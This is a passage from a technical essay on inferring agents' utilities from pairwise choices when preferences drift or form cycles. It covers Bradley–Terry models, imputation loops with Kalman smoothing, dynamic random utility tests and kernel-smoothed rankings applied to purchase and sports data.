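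Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the choices can give different utilities from the consistent part of the decomposition. If the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0 for C over A, and the agent answers each question equally often, the maximum-likelihood estimate puts A 0.75 above B and B 0.11 above C, instead of 1 and 0. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, explain that the model is fitted to probabilities, which are a nonlinear function of utility differences, so it may not recover the consistent part even in a balanced experiment. Their own model estimates both parts together, with a prior that shrinks the cyclic part towards zero unless the data support it. It assumes that repeated comparisons of a pair all have the same probability, which drift would violate.

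### A neural network trained on cyclic comparisons

An experiment posted on LessWrong in 2022, which niplav lists as related work, tested whether a neural network could recover utilities from such data. The data were simulated choices between pairs of items from an ordered list. The network was a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network, and it assigned each item a utility. Training minimized

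log(1 + e^(utility of the rejected item − utility of the chosen item)),

which is the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model.

With consistent choices, the loss was close to zero after 20,000 training steps, and the utilities rose by roughly equal amounts from one item to the next. The network also recovered the correct order when 10% of the choices were random. When the choice rule itself contained a loop, the network still approximated the order reasonably well, but the utilities of items near the loop were too close together.

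The experimenter hoped that this squeezing might measure the strength of preferences, since people tend to confuse options that they value about equally. That works if the contradictions come from noise that affects choices more when utilities are close. But drift can also squeeze utilities, as it did with A and B above, and the experiment did not simulate drift. The equal spacing in the consistent case isn't evidence about strength either, because simple gradient descent on one value per item tends towards equal gaps whatever the true gaps are.

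A commenter objected that the network was unnecessary because, with so few items, a table with one adjustable value per item can represent every possible utility function and should be much easier to train. The experimenter agreed that the network was overkill for the example but defended it as a model of larger problems, where a network could use similarities between items to estimate the utility of a new one. The objection is right for this experiment. With a table, the loss has no false minima where training could get stuck, so any remaining misfit would come from the data. The network also assigns one number to each item, so it can't represent a cycle any better. For a cycle of three options with equally many choices per pair, both the table and the network fit best when all the utilities are equal, which predicts the choices no better than a coin toss.

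### What the missing dates conceal

Without dates, the stated differences of 2, 1 and 0 have at least three explanations. C may have risen by 3 during the week. The agent's true utilities may have been 1, 0 and 0 all along, with each answer overstated by 1. Or its preferences may be stable but cyclic, perhaps because it judges each pair by a different standard. The decomposition gives the same remainder in all three cases.

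Asking about B and C again on Friday would help tell these explanations apart. If C had risen, the answer would change from 1 to −2. If the agent had made errors, repeated answers would scatter around 0. If its preferences were cyclic, it would answer 1 again. An observer who didn't keep the dates would average the 1 and the −2 and lose the evidence of the change. Birnbaum's repeated questions use the same logic.

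A remainder of zero doesn't rule out drift. Suppose the agent had answered all three questions on both days. The average differences would be 2 for A − B, −0.5 for B − C and −1.5 for C − A, which add up to zero. The fit would then recover the average utilities of 3, 1 and 1.5 exactly, with no sign that C's utility had changed. With stated differences, the remainder depends on when the observer asked each question as well as on how far preferences drifted.

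A remainder also doesn't always mean there is a cycle. If an agent with the fixed ranking A > B > C answers one question in ten at random and the rest correctly, the log-odds are 2.94 for A over B, 2.94 for B over C and −2.94 for C over A. These add up to 2.94, even though the agent's majority choices follow its ranking.

An analyst can use the dates of choices to reduce the effect of drift without modeling it. Jiang and colleagues ranked six films from Netflix ratings collected over 74 months, during which three films' average scores fell and three rose. They compared two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. This cancels any change that affects a customer's ratings of both films equally, such as the customer becoming more generous. It doesn't cancel a change in which film people prefer, because they then pooled the months. When they used only which film scored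 higher, the cyclic share was 30%.

An observer can sometimes rule out drift. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) read choice probabilities directly from 20 language models, which compute the same probabilities whenever they receive the same input. Many of the models substantially violated transitivity. When a model had no record of its earlier choices, these violations could not have come from preferences changing over time, though they may partly reflect how the questions were presented.

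The best treatment of a cycle depends on its cause. *The transitive core* (Nishimura, 2018) derives a rule for inferring true preferences when mistakes have made the observed ones nontransitive. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) instead adds a cyclic component to the Bradley–Terry model, which should improve predictions if the cycle is stable. If the cycle arose because drift made new answers contradict old ones, this component would preserve a contradiction that the agent may never repeat.

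### Who should resolve the inconsistency

Minimal editing and Hodge decomposition both choose the consistent preferences closest to the data by some mathematical measure. A commenter on niplav's draft objected that resolving conflicts between human preferences should eventually take into account people's meta-preferences (their preferences about which preferences to have), and not just look for the simplest solution. Someone who misread Friday's question would want to keep Monday's ranking, while someone who had changed their mind would want Friday's. A person who endorses judging each pair by a different standard might not want the cycle removed.

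niplav's position is not far from this. The draft suggests telling the agent about its inconsistencies and the best ways to resolve them, or acting on the resolved preferences when trying to help. niplav (2023) also says that the underlying standard of consistency, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for maximizing expected utility, was a choice of convenience and not an endorsement of them as an ideal.

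The objection is persuasive when the observer can ask people about their meta-preferences, because the comparisons alone don't determine which answer to discard. But meta-preferences may also conflict or drift, and animals can't report them. People may report theirs incorrectly, so the observer would have to estimate the meta-preferences too.

Another idea from the discussion of the draft was to build meta-preferences into the method, for example by penalizing some edits more than others. Least squares can do this with weights. If the agent says that its latest view should count for more, the observer could give Friday's answer four times the weight of the others. A would then be 0.67 above B, and C would be 0.33 above B instead of level with it. That is closer to the agent's utilities on Friday, when A and C were both about 2 above B.

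## Imputing unobserved utilities and re-estimating in a loop

An observer who knows when the agent made each choice can fit a model of drifting utilities and estimate their whole path. But a choice shows only which option had the higher latent utility, not by how much. To get around this, the observer can fill in latent utilities that agree with the choices, estimate the path as if these values were measurements, use the new path to fill them in again, and repeat.

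### One pass through the loop

Take a probit model with two options, and let d_t be the utility of A minus the utility of B at choice t:

d_t = d_(t−1) + step, where the steps are normal with variance q

z_t = d_t + noise, where the noise is normal with variance 1

The agent chooses A when z_t, the difference in latent utility, is above zero. The observer has to estimate both the path of d and the drift variance q. The observer fixes the noise variance at 1 because choices don't determine the unit of utility.

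Data augmentation starts from a guess at the path and at q, and repeats three steps:

1. For each choice, draw z_t from a normal distribution with mean d_t and standard deviation 1, keeping only positive values if the agent chose A and only negative values if it chose B.
2. Draw a new path, given these values of z.
3. Draw a new q, given the sizes of the steps in the new path.

The observer discards the early rounds. The later utility paths are a sample of those that are plausible given the choices and the model, so their average estimates the true path and their spread measures the uncertainty in that estimate.

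Expectation–maximization replaces the draws with averages. If φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d, the average latent difference is

d + φ(d) / Φ(d) if the agent chose A, and

d − φ(d) / (1 − Φ(d)) if it chose B.

With a predicted difference of 0.5, the imputed value is 1.01 after a choice of A and −0.64 after a choice of B. Choosing B moves it further from the prediction because B is less likely. If the agent chooses A 69% of the time, as the model predicts, the imputed values average 0.5 and the estimate doesn't change.

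Now suppose the difference is fixed and the agent chose A 80 times out of 100. The average of the imputed values, (80 × 1.01 − 20 × 0.64)/100 = 0.68, becomes the new estimate. The next two passes give 0.76 and 0.80, and the estimates converge to the maximum-likelihood value of 0.84.

### Filtering and smoothing

When the difference drifts, the observer can't simply average the imputed values. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) describes filtering and smoothing for players whose skills change between matches, a problem with the same structure. Filtering estimates the current state from the results so far, and smoothing revises earlier estimates using later results. Exact formulas tend to exist only when the model is linear and normal, or when the state has a moderate number of possible values. A model of choices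 is neither linear nor normal, but it becomes both once the observer has filled in z.

The filter for that case is the Kalman filter. Let m be the estimate after the previous choice and C its variance. Drift raises the variance to C + q, and the next imputed value then moves the estimate to

m + K × (z − m), with K = (C + q) / (C + q + 1).

The new variance is equal to K. Smoothing starts from the last estimate and works backwards. If s is the smoothed value for the next choice, the smoothed value for this one is

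m + [C / (C + q)] × (s − m).

The table shows a first pass of expectation–maximization for an agent who chose A twice and then B twice. The observer starts by guessing that d was 0 throughout, with a prior variance of 1 for the first value and q = 0.25.

| Choice | Imputed value | Filtered estimate | Smoothed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| B | −0.80 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
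| B | −0.80 | −0.31 | −0.31 |

After two choices of A, the filter estimates the difference at 0.57. Smoothing lowers this estimate to 0.09, because the next two choices are B, which makes a strong preference for A at that point less plausible. In the next pass, the observer imputes again around the smoothed path, and the first imputed value rises from 0.80 to 0.87. Data augmentation uses the same formulas but draws each point of the path from a normal distribution around the smoothed value instead of using that value.

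Updating the drift variance, q, takes more care because smoothing flattens a path, making its steps smaller than the agent's real ones. The smoothed steps in the table have an average square of 0.03, far below the 0.25 that the observer assumed. If the observer set q to 0.03, the next path would be flatter still, and after enough passes the estimated drift could disappear. A correct update adds the variance of the uncertainty about each step to the step's square. Data augmentation does this automatically, since the drawn paths are as rough as real ones would be under the model. Duffield and colleagues note that many methods for estimating such parameters need the smoothed path, and that a filter with poor parameter values can be badly wrong.

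With many options, the observer also has to decide whether to track how the estimates depend on each other. If A beats B and B later turns out to be better than it seemed, the estimate of A's utility should go up too. Duffield and colleagues describe a nearly universal shortcut for rating players, who are the options in their setting. It tracks each player separately and ignores these dependencies, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of players and matches.

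### What determines the speed

Observing the latent utility difference behind a choice would give Fisher information of 1 about its mean, d. Observing only the choice gives φ(d)² / [Φ(d)(1 − Φ(d))], which is 0.64 at indifference (d = 0), so 36% of the information is missing there. Near the solution, each step of expectation–maximization multiplies the remaining error by this missing fraction.

In data augmentation with many choices, the same share is approximately the correlation between one draw of d and the next, so the more information is missing, the less each new draw adds. The last column of the table gives the number of independent draws that would be as informative as 1,000 successive ones.

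| True difference | Chance of choosing A | Information missing | Steps to cut the error to 1% | Worth of 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 36% | 5 | 467 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 56% | 8 | 281 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 87% | 33 | 70 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 99% | 314 | 7 |

Collecting more choices doesn't reduce the number of steps the loop needs, because it adds observed and missing information in the same proportion. Strong preferences slow the loop and are also the ones that choices measure least accurately. Standard optimizers fit a one-parameter probit model in far fewer steps, so the loop is worthwhile mainly for models with many linked parts, such as a long path with an unknown drift variance. Expectation–maximization can also fit rewards that switch abruptly, by treating the unseen switches as the missing data.

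Slow convergence can make the estimate appear settled while it is still changing. If the utility difference is 2, an observer who stops when a step changes the estimate by only 0.01 is still about 0.07 from the answer. If the agent always chose A, no finite answer exists, but each step adds less than 0.005 once the estimate passes 3.

When utilities drift, the average level of the path is usually the slowest part to settle. The shape settles sooner because the drift model links neighbouring points, but the model contains no information about the path's overall level. Drawing one point at a time, with its neighbours held fixed, can be very slow for long series, so the usual method is to draw the entire path at once.

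### Conjoint studies with changing tastes

Marketing researchers were early users of such models. In conjoint analysis, they ask people to evaluate a series of products described by their attributes, and infer how much weight each person gives to each attribute. Liechty, Fong and DeSarbo (2005), in *Dynamic Models Incorporating Individual Heterogeneity*, let these weights change during the questionnaire as people learn, tire or get bored. Their models have a common trend over time, and individuals can vary around it.

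They tested the models on simulated people who each rated 27 products. The technical appendix by Liechty, Fong and DeSarbo (2004) describes three kinds of change:

- **Fatigue.** The weights stay centred on the person's true values, but from a random point in the second half they fluctuate more.
- **Learning.** The weights drift towards the true values, at a roughly exponential rate.
- **Simplification.** The person suddenly stops caring about an attribute, and its weight switches to around zero. Whether this happens to a given attribute depends on how close to zero its weight already was.

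The dynamic models had advantages over static ones on these data. Liechty and colleagues also found that the order of the products matters when weights change, and they recommend a counterbalanced design, in which different people see the products in different orders. If everyone sees the same apartment tenth and rates it lower than expected, they may have started to care more about the rent or less about the view, and ratings of one apartment aren't enough to tell which. If different people see different apartments tenth, comparing their ratings can separate the two explanations.

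Because these were ratings, the observer already had noisy measurements of utility and needed only the filtering and smoothing part of the loop. *Evolutionary Preference/Utility Functions* (DeSarbo, Fong and colleagues, 2005) applied a related method to students' preferences for apartments, and in simulations the method recovered several kinds of change. *Modeling Parametric Evolution in a Random Utility Framework* (Menzefricke, Feinberg and Kim, 2005) dealt with choices and let the parameters of a random utility model depend on their earlier values.

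### Eight years of purchases

*Modeling preference evolution in discrete choice models* (Lachaab, Ansari and colleagues, 2006) uses the full loop. It analyzes 5,781 purchases made by 300 American households between 1984 and 1992. The households chose among four brands of a household product that the researchers could not name. A brand's utility depended on its regular price, any discount, and a general liking for the brand.

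Each household's weights were the sum of a population average, which could change every month, and a household deviation, which stayed fixed for all 91 months. In each round the researchers drew 17,343 latent utility differences, three for each purchase, then the path of the population average, the household deviations and the variances. They ran 150,000 rounds and discarded the first 50,000.

They compared models by marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the whole dataset before any fitting. Its logarithm is a sum over purchases, so it can be converted into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a model gives to the brand bought, based on earlier purchases. Guessing at random among four brands would score 0.25.

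| Model | Log marginal likelihood | Typical probability of the brand bought |
|---|---|---|
| Same fixed weights for every household | −7,314 | 0.28 |
| Same weights for every household, changing over time | −6,635 | 0.32 |
| Households differ, fixed weights | −4,839 | 0.43 |
| Households differ, fresh population average each month | −4,613 | 0.45 |
| Households differ, population average drifts | −4,529 | 0.46 |

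Letting preferences change over time improved the fit over the best static model, but by much less than letting them differ between households did. A model in which the average preference only fluctuates captured nearly three quarters of that improvement, so most of it came from letting the average vary at all. Lachaab and colleagues therefore describe the evidence for change as strong and the evidence for any particular form of change as weaker. The technique they used to estimate these likelihoods is also known to be unstable, which is another reason not to read much into the difference between the last two rows.

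The weight on price showed the clearest trend, going from about −0.05 to −0.18, while the weight on discounts was roughly stable. A general fall in noise would have magnified both weights, so it can't explain the trend. Market shares barely changed in the long run, so the trend would not have been visible from how often people chose each brand. The static model did not capture it either. It estimated that a 1% price rise would reduce the leading brand's share by 0.29%, compared with 0.63% in the drifting model.

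How fast price sensitivity changed is less certain, because the researchers' prior may have partly determined the estimate. They set the prior monthly variance of the price weight at 0.002, and the estimate was also 0.002. The estimates for the three brand preferences were two to four times the prior value, so the purchase data clearly influenced them.

### Comparisons that nobody asked

The average household bought the product about once every 12 weeks, so in most months it made no choice. The model still gives it utilities for those months, based on what other households bought. Because the deviations are fixed, every household must follow the population's path, which Lachaab and colleagues concede may be unrealistic. Consider a household whose price weight moved the other way, from −0.18 to −0.05, with purchases spread evenly over the period. Its average weight is the same as the population's,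 so the model would estimate a deviation near zero and a final weight of about −0.18, although the true final weight is −0.05.

A latent utility imputed for an actual choice has to agree with that choice, but only the model constrains an imputed answer to a question the agent never faced. Suppose B is 1 better than C on Monday and C then gains 3, as in the earlier example, but on Friday the observer asks only about A and B. If the model lets the difference between B and C take daily steps with a standard deviation of 0.5, its draws for Friday will be centred on 1 with a standard deviation of about 1, so the true value of −2 is three standard deviations away. An observer who fills in the average instead of drawing gets 1, with no indication of how uncertain that value is.

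Redrawing unasked answers in every round leaves the final distribution unchanged but slows the loop. If an observer near indifference adds one imaginary question for every real one, the share of missing information rises from 36% to 68%, and cutting the error to 1% of its starting value takes about 12 steps instead of 5.

Filling in the missing answers once and then treating them as data makes the estimates look more precise than they are. A hundred real choices near indifference give a standard error of 0.125. Adding 900 imputed latent utilities and treating all 1,000 as measurements would lower the apparent standard error to 0.032, although the observer has learned nothing. The completed data also can't show whether the agent's preferences are consistent, because a model with one utility per option fills in only answers that fit some ranking. Cycles therefore become rarer the more the observer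 imputes.

### Testing whether any changing utilities would fit

Normal steps, constant noise and a shared path are assumptions that could be wrong, and economists have asked what remains testable without them. *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior* (Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues, 2023) uses a dynamic random utility model in which each person has a utility function in each period and picks the available option with the highest utility. Utilities can vary in any way across periods and people. The only restriction is that their distribution must not depend on which menus people face.

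Suppose there are three options and two periods, and each person answers one question comparing two options in each period. A person can hold any of six rankings in each period, which makes 36 combinations. The data are the shares of people who give each pair of answers to each pair of questions. The model fits if some division of the population among the 36 combinations reproduces all these shares. With a single period, this is the condition Regenwetter's group tested, which requires the three choice probabilities around a cycle to add up to between 1 and 2.

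A second period adds new restrictions. In one example from Kashaev and colleagues, people all choose from the same budget in the first period, then face one of two budgets in the second. Half of those who later face one budget choose from a certain part of the first-period budget, compared with two thirds of those who later face the other. A later budget can't affect the utilities that people already have, so no process of changing utilities could produce these data. Yet if the two groups are equally large, their combined first-period choices satisfy the ordinary random utility model, so detecting the violation requires panel data, which follow the same people across periods.

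The model also limits how many people can contradict themselves. With two overlapping budgets, anyone who would make a contradictory pair of purchases when facing the budgets in one order would make a particular consistent pair in the other order. So the number of people who would make the contradictory pair can't exceed the number who would make the consistent one, however much tastes change.

Combining the periods can produce the opposite mistake, because drift can make consistent people's choices form a cycle. Suppose everyone prefers A to B on Monday, B to C on Wednesday and C to A on Friday, and the observer asks only about that day's pair. The three choice probabilities add up to 3, so an observer who ignored the dates would reject every random utility model.

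Kashaev and colleagues also use menus that nobody faced, but their test is safer than imputation because it doesn't rely on one filled-in set of choices. It rejects the model only if no set of choices from those menus would be compatible with both the data and the model.

The test makes so few assumptions that any single sequence of choices passes it, because a different utility function for each choice will always fit. The observer needs at least two different sequences of menus, and even then the test doesn't produce a path of utilities.

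Kashaev and colleagues applied this test to 2,135 people recruited online, who made a series of choices between pairs of lotteries. The choices of 8% were inconsistent with any fixed utility function. The test did not reject a model with changing utilities, and simulations suggested it would probably have detected a failure of that model. This doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed, because the model counts an error in evaluating a lottery as a change in utility. The test did reject a version that required everyone to maximize expected utility in each period. Observers who impute latent utilities from an expected-utility formula therefore may not be able to make it fit just by letting its parameters drift.

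Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, prove that choices across periods are testable even when the utility process is arbitrary. They also point out that such choices may seem to depend on past choices when they don't. If half a population always prefers A and half always prefers B, those who chose A yesterday will choose it again today. Yesterday's choice predicts today's because it reveals a fixed preference, though the pattern looks like habit.

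### When the agent expects to choose again

These methods all treat each choice as evidence about the options available at that moment. But an agent who knows the same choice will return tomorrow may take that into account, as Lu and Saito (2020) show in *Repeated Choice*. In their example, an agent chooses every day between $3 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. Repetition can make the gamble feel safer, because a bad result today may be followed by a good one tomorrow.

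How repetition affects the agent's choices depends on its aversion to risk and its desire for steady consumption over time. In the standard model of discounted expected utility, one parameter governs both, and repetition has no effect. Lu and Saito use Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate the two. If risk aversion is the stronger trait, the agent gambles more when the choice repeats, and an observer who ignores the repetition will underestimate its risk aversion. If the desire for steady consumption is stronger, the observer will overestimate the agent's risk aversion.

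The effect can be large. In a numerical example, Lu and Saito drew relative risk aversion uniformly between 0.5 and 0.97 and the desire for steadiness between 0 and 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.9. This agent would always take the $3 if it chose only once, but it took the gamble 82% of the time when the choice repeated every day. That share stayed between 75% and 84% for discount factors from 0.7 to 0.99.

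Even a moderately risk-averse agent would take this gamble over $3, because it is worth $5 on average, so Lu and Saito go too far in saying that an observer would probably conclude that the agent loves risk. The choices would still imply that the agent's risk aversion was below 0.42 on 82% of days, when it was never below 0.5. The agent in the example has no other income and consumes each payment on the day it arrives. The bias should be smaller for people who gamble for a few dollars in an experiment and live on their wages.

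The bias also depends on how often the agent faces the choice, which matters more to an observer looking for drift. An agent whose risk aversion is the stronger trait gambles more as the interval between choices shortens, and Lu and Saito cite a 2007 experiment in which rhesus macaques did the same. If the observer moves from weekly to daily sessions halfway through a study, the loop's estimate of such an agent's risk aversion will therefore fall even if the agent's preferences never changed. Keeping the interval constant prevents this false drift, although the estimated level of risk aversion may still be wrong.

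## Estimating utilities from a moving window of comparisons

The imputation loop requires a model of how utilities move from one choice to the next. An observer who assumes only that utilities change slowly can instead estimate them from a window of choices made close to the moment of interest. The estimate is noisy if the window is short, because it contains few choices, but a long window includes choices made when the agent's preferences were different.

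### How long the window should be

Suppose an agent is nearly indifferent between two options and their utility difference drifts steadily by v per choice. The observer estimates the current difference from the last w choices. These are w/2 choices old on average, so the estimate lags behind the true value by about vw/2. Near indifference each choice contributes 0.25 to the Fisher information, which makes the variance 4/w. The mean squared error is therefore about

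(vw/2)² + 4/w.

Setting the slope to zero gives v²w/2 = 4/w², so the best window is

w = (8/v²)^(1/3).

For a drift of 0.01 per choice, the best window is 43 choices long, with a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 0.37. For a drift of 0.001, the best window is 200 choices long, with a typical error of 0.17.

With the best window, the typical error is √3 × v^(1/3), which doesn't depend on the total number of choices. If the difference drifts by 0.01 per choice, the best window is 43 choices, and an observer with 10,000 choices on record can estimate the current utilities no better than one with 43. Using a moderately wrong window raises the error only a little. Halving the window raises it from 0.37 to 0.44, and doubling the window raises it to 0.48.

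The best window is much longer if the drift is a random walk, in which each step is as likely to go up as down. The steps partly cancel, so drift adds only σ²w/3 to the mean squared error, where σ is the standard deviation of a step. The best window is then √12/σ, or 346 choices when σ = 0.01, which gives a typical error of 0.15. The shorter window is safer when the kind of drift is unknown, because using 43 choices on the random walk gives an error of 0.31, while using 346 on the steady drift gives one of about 1.7. Updating an estimate with a constant step size after every choice involves the same trade-off.

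### Asking more often

More choices do help if they come from the same period. The table shows the effect for a utility difference that drifts by 0.1 a day regardless of how many questions the observer asks.

| Choices per day | Drift per choice | Best window | Window in days | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 43 choices | 4.3 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 200 choices | 2.0 | 0.17 |
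| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 928 choices | 0.9 | 0.08 |

Halving the error takes eight times as many choices per day, compared with four times as many when utilities are fixed. If utilities follow a random walk, it takes sixteen times as many.

Karlé and Tyagi (2021), in *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model*, prove a result for many options that matches the two-option calculation. They observe comparisons at T evenly spaced times within a fixed period, and assume only a limit on how fast any choice probability can change. The best window then contains a number of time points proportional to T^(2/3), and the error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3). In their simulations with 100 time points, the window with the lowest error was close to the predicted one.

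If people repeat answers they remember, very frequent questions yield less information than these formulas assume.

### Smoothing the comparisons with a kernel

A window with sharp edges counts a choice fully until it drops out. Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, use weights that decline gradually instead. To estimate utilities at time t, they first compute a weighted number of wins for each ordered pair of options:

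W_ij(t) = Σ K((s − t)/h), summed over the times s at which i beat j.

K is the kernel, a function that gives less weight to more distant comparisons, and h is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weight declines. They then fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the weighted wins, by choosing the utilities u that maximize

Σ_ij W_ij(t) × log[ 1 / (1 + e^(u_j − u_i)) ].

Repeating this for every t gives a path of utilities. With a Gaussian kernel, K(x) = e^(−x²/2) up to a constant, a comparison one bandwidth away from t counts 61% as much as one at t, and a comparison two bandwidths away counts 14% as much.

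With two options, the estimate is the logarithm of the ratio of weighted wins. Suppose an agent chose A, A, B, A and B on five consecutive days, and the observer wants to estimate A's utility minus B's on the fifth day with a bandwidth of two days. The weights are 0.14, 0.32, 0.61, 0.88 and 1. A's weighted wins add up to 1.34 and B's to 1.61, so the estimated difference is log(1.34/1.61) = −0.18, even though A was chosen on three of the five days.

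The bandwidth matters far more than the shape of the kernel. For the steadily drifting difference above, the best Gaussian weights reduce the typical error by only about 3% compared with the best equal-weight window.

As with fixed utilities, the condition for a unique solution is that every group of options has at least one win against the rest, but here that win must have nonzero weight at time t. Gaussian weights are never zero, so if the complete record meets this condition, the smoothed data meet it at every moment. Bong and colleagues simulated 10 options at 10 time points. When every pair was compared once at each time point, separate Bradley–Terry fits had unique solutions at all 10 time points in only 2% of the datasets. With four comparisons per pair, this rose to 92%. Smoothing always gave a unique solution.

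But a unique solution can still be bad. If A has beaten B ten times recently and lost to it only once, five bandwidths ago, that loss has a weight of about 0.000004, and the estimated utility difference is close to 15.

The error bound in the paper applies to the largest error across all N options. With high probability, it is at most

48 × M(t) × (δ + Ch).

M(t) is the ratio between the highest and lowest strengths (the exponentials of the utilities), δ measures how unevenly the observer compared the pairs, and C is a constant. The bandwidth is of order (log N / NT)^(1/3), where T is the smallest number of comparisons for any pair. If the observer compared every pair equally often, δ is zero and the error shrinks at the same rate as the bandwidth, but otherwise the bound does not go to zero.

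This result is useful for the rate of convergence but not for error bars. With utilities spread over a range of 2, M(t) is 7.4, and the theorem applies only if δ + Ch is below about 0.001. The theorem has the advantage of not assuming the Bradley–Terry model is correct. If the model is wrong, the estimate converges to the utilities that best approximate the true choice probabilities at that moment.

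### Choosing the bandwidth from the data

The best bandwidth depends on how fast preferences drift, which the observer usually doesn't know. Bong and colleagues choose it by leave-one-out cross-validation. They remove one comparison, fit the model to the rest with a given bandwidth, and record the log probability that the fitted model assigns to the removed comparison. They repeat this for every comparison, average the results, and choose the bandwidth with the highest average. In one of their simulations, the chosen bandwidth was 3% of the observation period.

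This procedure can select too wide a bandwidth for estimating the agent's current utilities. Most of the removed comparisons have neighbours on both sides, and under steady drift the errors from earlier and later neighbours cancel. The latest moment has no later neighbours, so the errors there don't cancel. If the utility difference drifts by 0.01 per choice, a window of 200 choices centred on a past moment gives an estimate with almost no bias, but at the end of the record only the 100 earlier choices remain, and the estimate lags by about 0.5. An observer who wants current utilities should test each bandwidth by predicting the next choice from earlier ones only.

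### Ranking by a random walk

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model at every moment requires a separate numerical search each time. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, replace the search with a calculation on a Markov chain, and call the method Kernel Rank Centrality. Imagine a walker who moves among n options. From option i, the walker moves to option j with probability

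(1/n) × (the kernel-weighted share of comparisons in which j beat i),

and otherwise stays put. The walker tends to leave options that lose and to stay at options that win. In the long run, the share of time spent at each option estimates its strength, and the logarithm of that share estimates its utility up to a constant.

With two options, the random walk's estimate matches the kernel-smoothed maximum-likelihood estimate. With more, the two can differ if drift within the window has made the comparisons contradictory. In the earlier example of a cycle, where the log-odds were 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0 for C over A, maximum likelihood put B 0.11 above C. The random walk puts B 0.17 below C, because C won half its comparisons with A, the strongest option. The random walk also uses only the share of wins for each pair, so a pair compared once counts as much as a pair compared fifty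 times.

Karlé and Tyagi use the same random walk with equal weights inside a window, and found it much faster than the maximum likelihood estimator from Bong and colleagues. With 100 options and 150 time points, the random walk took 13 seconds and maximum likelihood took 66. With 400 options and 50 time points, they took 27 and 252 seconds. The two methods had similar errors.

Tian and colleagues also give formulas for updating the result exactly, without recomputing everything, when a new comparison arrives. These formulas apply to a fixed moment t. With a Gaussian kernel, moving to a later moment changes the relative weights of all the old comparisons, so the formulas no longer apply.

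Their bound on the relative error in strengths is

C₁ / √(nMh) + C₂ h²,

where M is the smallest number of comparisons for any pair. The first term comes from noise and the second from drift. The best bandwidth is proportional to (nM)^(−1/5), and the error to (nM)^(−2/5), so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many comparisons instead of 8.

This faster rate comes from a stronger assumption, so it is not a reason to prefer the random walk. Tian and colleagues assume that strengths follow smooth curves whose rate of change is also smooth. In a window centred on t, steady drift then cancels out and only the curvature of the path causes bias. The result applies inside the observation period, but at the end of the record the drift no longer cancels and the slower rate returns.

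### How far to trust the error bars

Tian and colleagues prove that the estimated strengths are approximately normally distributed around the true values plus a bias proportional to h², and give a formula for their variance. The observer can use this result to calculate confidence intervals. Earlier work on the dynamic model had no comparable theory for them. In their analysis of professional basketball, Tian and colleagues estimated a probability of 0.51 that the Golden State Warriors would beat the Houston Rockets at the end of the 2017–18 season, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.57, calculated without accounting for the bias.

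With two options and steady drift, the window that minimizes the error produces a lag of about 0.71 standard errors, whatever the speed of the drift. A 95% interval that ignores this lag contains the true current difference only 89% of the time. Halving the window raises coverage to about 94% but increases the typical error by 19%. Tian and colleagues also used a deliberately narrow bandwidth when they checked the normal approximation by simulation.

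### Simulations and sports results

The main simulation by Bong and colleagues had 50 options, 50 time points and one comparison of every pair at each time point. When the data came from a Bradley–Terry model, the smoothed estimates placed an option 2.29 ranks from its true position on average. Ranking options by their win rate and fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model at each time point both gave an average error of 3.75 ranks. When the data did not follow the model, the average errors were 5.48 ranks with smoothing and about 10.7 with either alternative. A random ranking would be off by 16.7 ranks on average.

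Smoothing barely improved the predictions of individual comparisons. Both Bradley–Terry methods mispredicted 37% of held-out results in the first case and 49% in the second, which is barely better than chance. An observer can therefore learn a good deal about a ranking from choices that are almost unpredictable individually. The methods that smoothing was compared with used no information from neighbouring time points, so the test shows that pooling some choices helps, but it doesn't measure the harm from pooling too many.

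Tian and colleagues ran a simulation with 10 options and 50 comparisons per pair. The error first fell as they widened the bandwidth, then rose until it matched that of a static method that pools all the comparisons. The random walk and a version of the maximum-likelihood estimator had nearly the same error at every bandwidth.

They then predicted the winners of basketball games in three seasons, using only earlier games from a record that began seven seasons before. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

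| Bandwidth | Kernel Rank Centrality | Kernel-smoothed maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seasons | 63.0% | 62.4% |
| 0.5 seasons | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| 1 season | 63.8% | 63.6% |
| 1.5 seasons | 61.7% | 61.9% |
| No weighting by time | 59.3% | 59.5% |

Elo, a widely used sports rating system, scored 63.6%. The test covered 3,690 games, so the random walk's best result beat Elo's by about ten games, which could easily be chance. The gain over the static version, about 170 games, is much more convincing. Bandwidths from a tenth of a season to a full season gave similar results, as one would expect if moderate errors in window width do little harm.

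The American football data are sparser, with 32 teams and only 16 games in each of 16 rounds. Bong and colleagues report that at the end of each of five seasons, six to ten of their top ten teams were also in Elo's top ten. When Karlé and Tyagi repeated the exercise, their estimated strengths correlated with the Elo ratings at between 0.28 and 0.52, compared with between −0.34 and 0.09 for the maximum-likelihood estimator. They also report that the rank correlations with Elo were close to zero for both methods, which is hard to reconcile with the overlap in the top ten. In 2011, eight of the maximum-likelihood estimator's top ten teams were also in Elo's, which would normally imply a rank correlation of around 0.3, but the reported figure is −0.05. Elo ratings are also estimates and use the margin of victory, so this test is weak evidence for either method.

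### When comparisons are sparse

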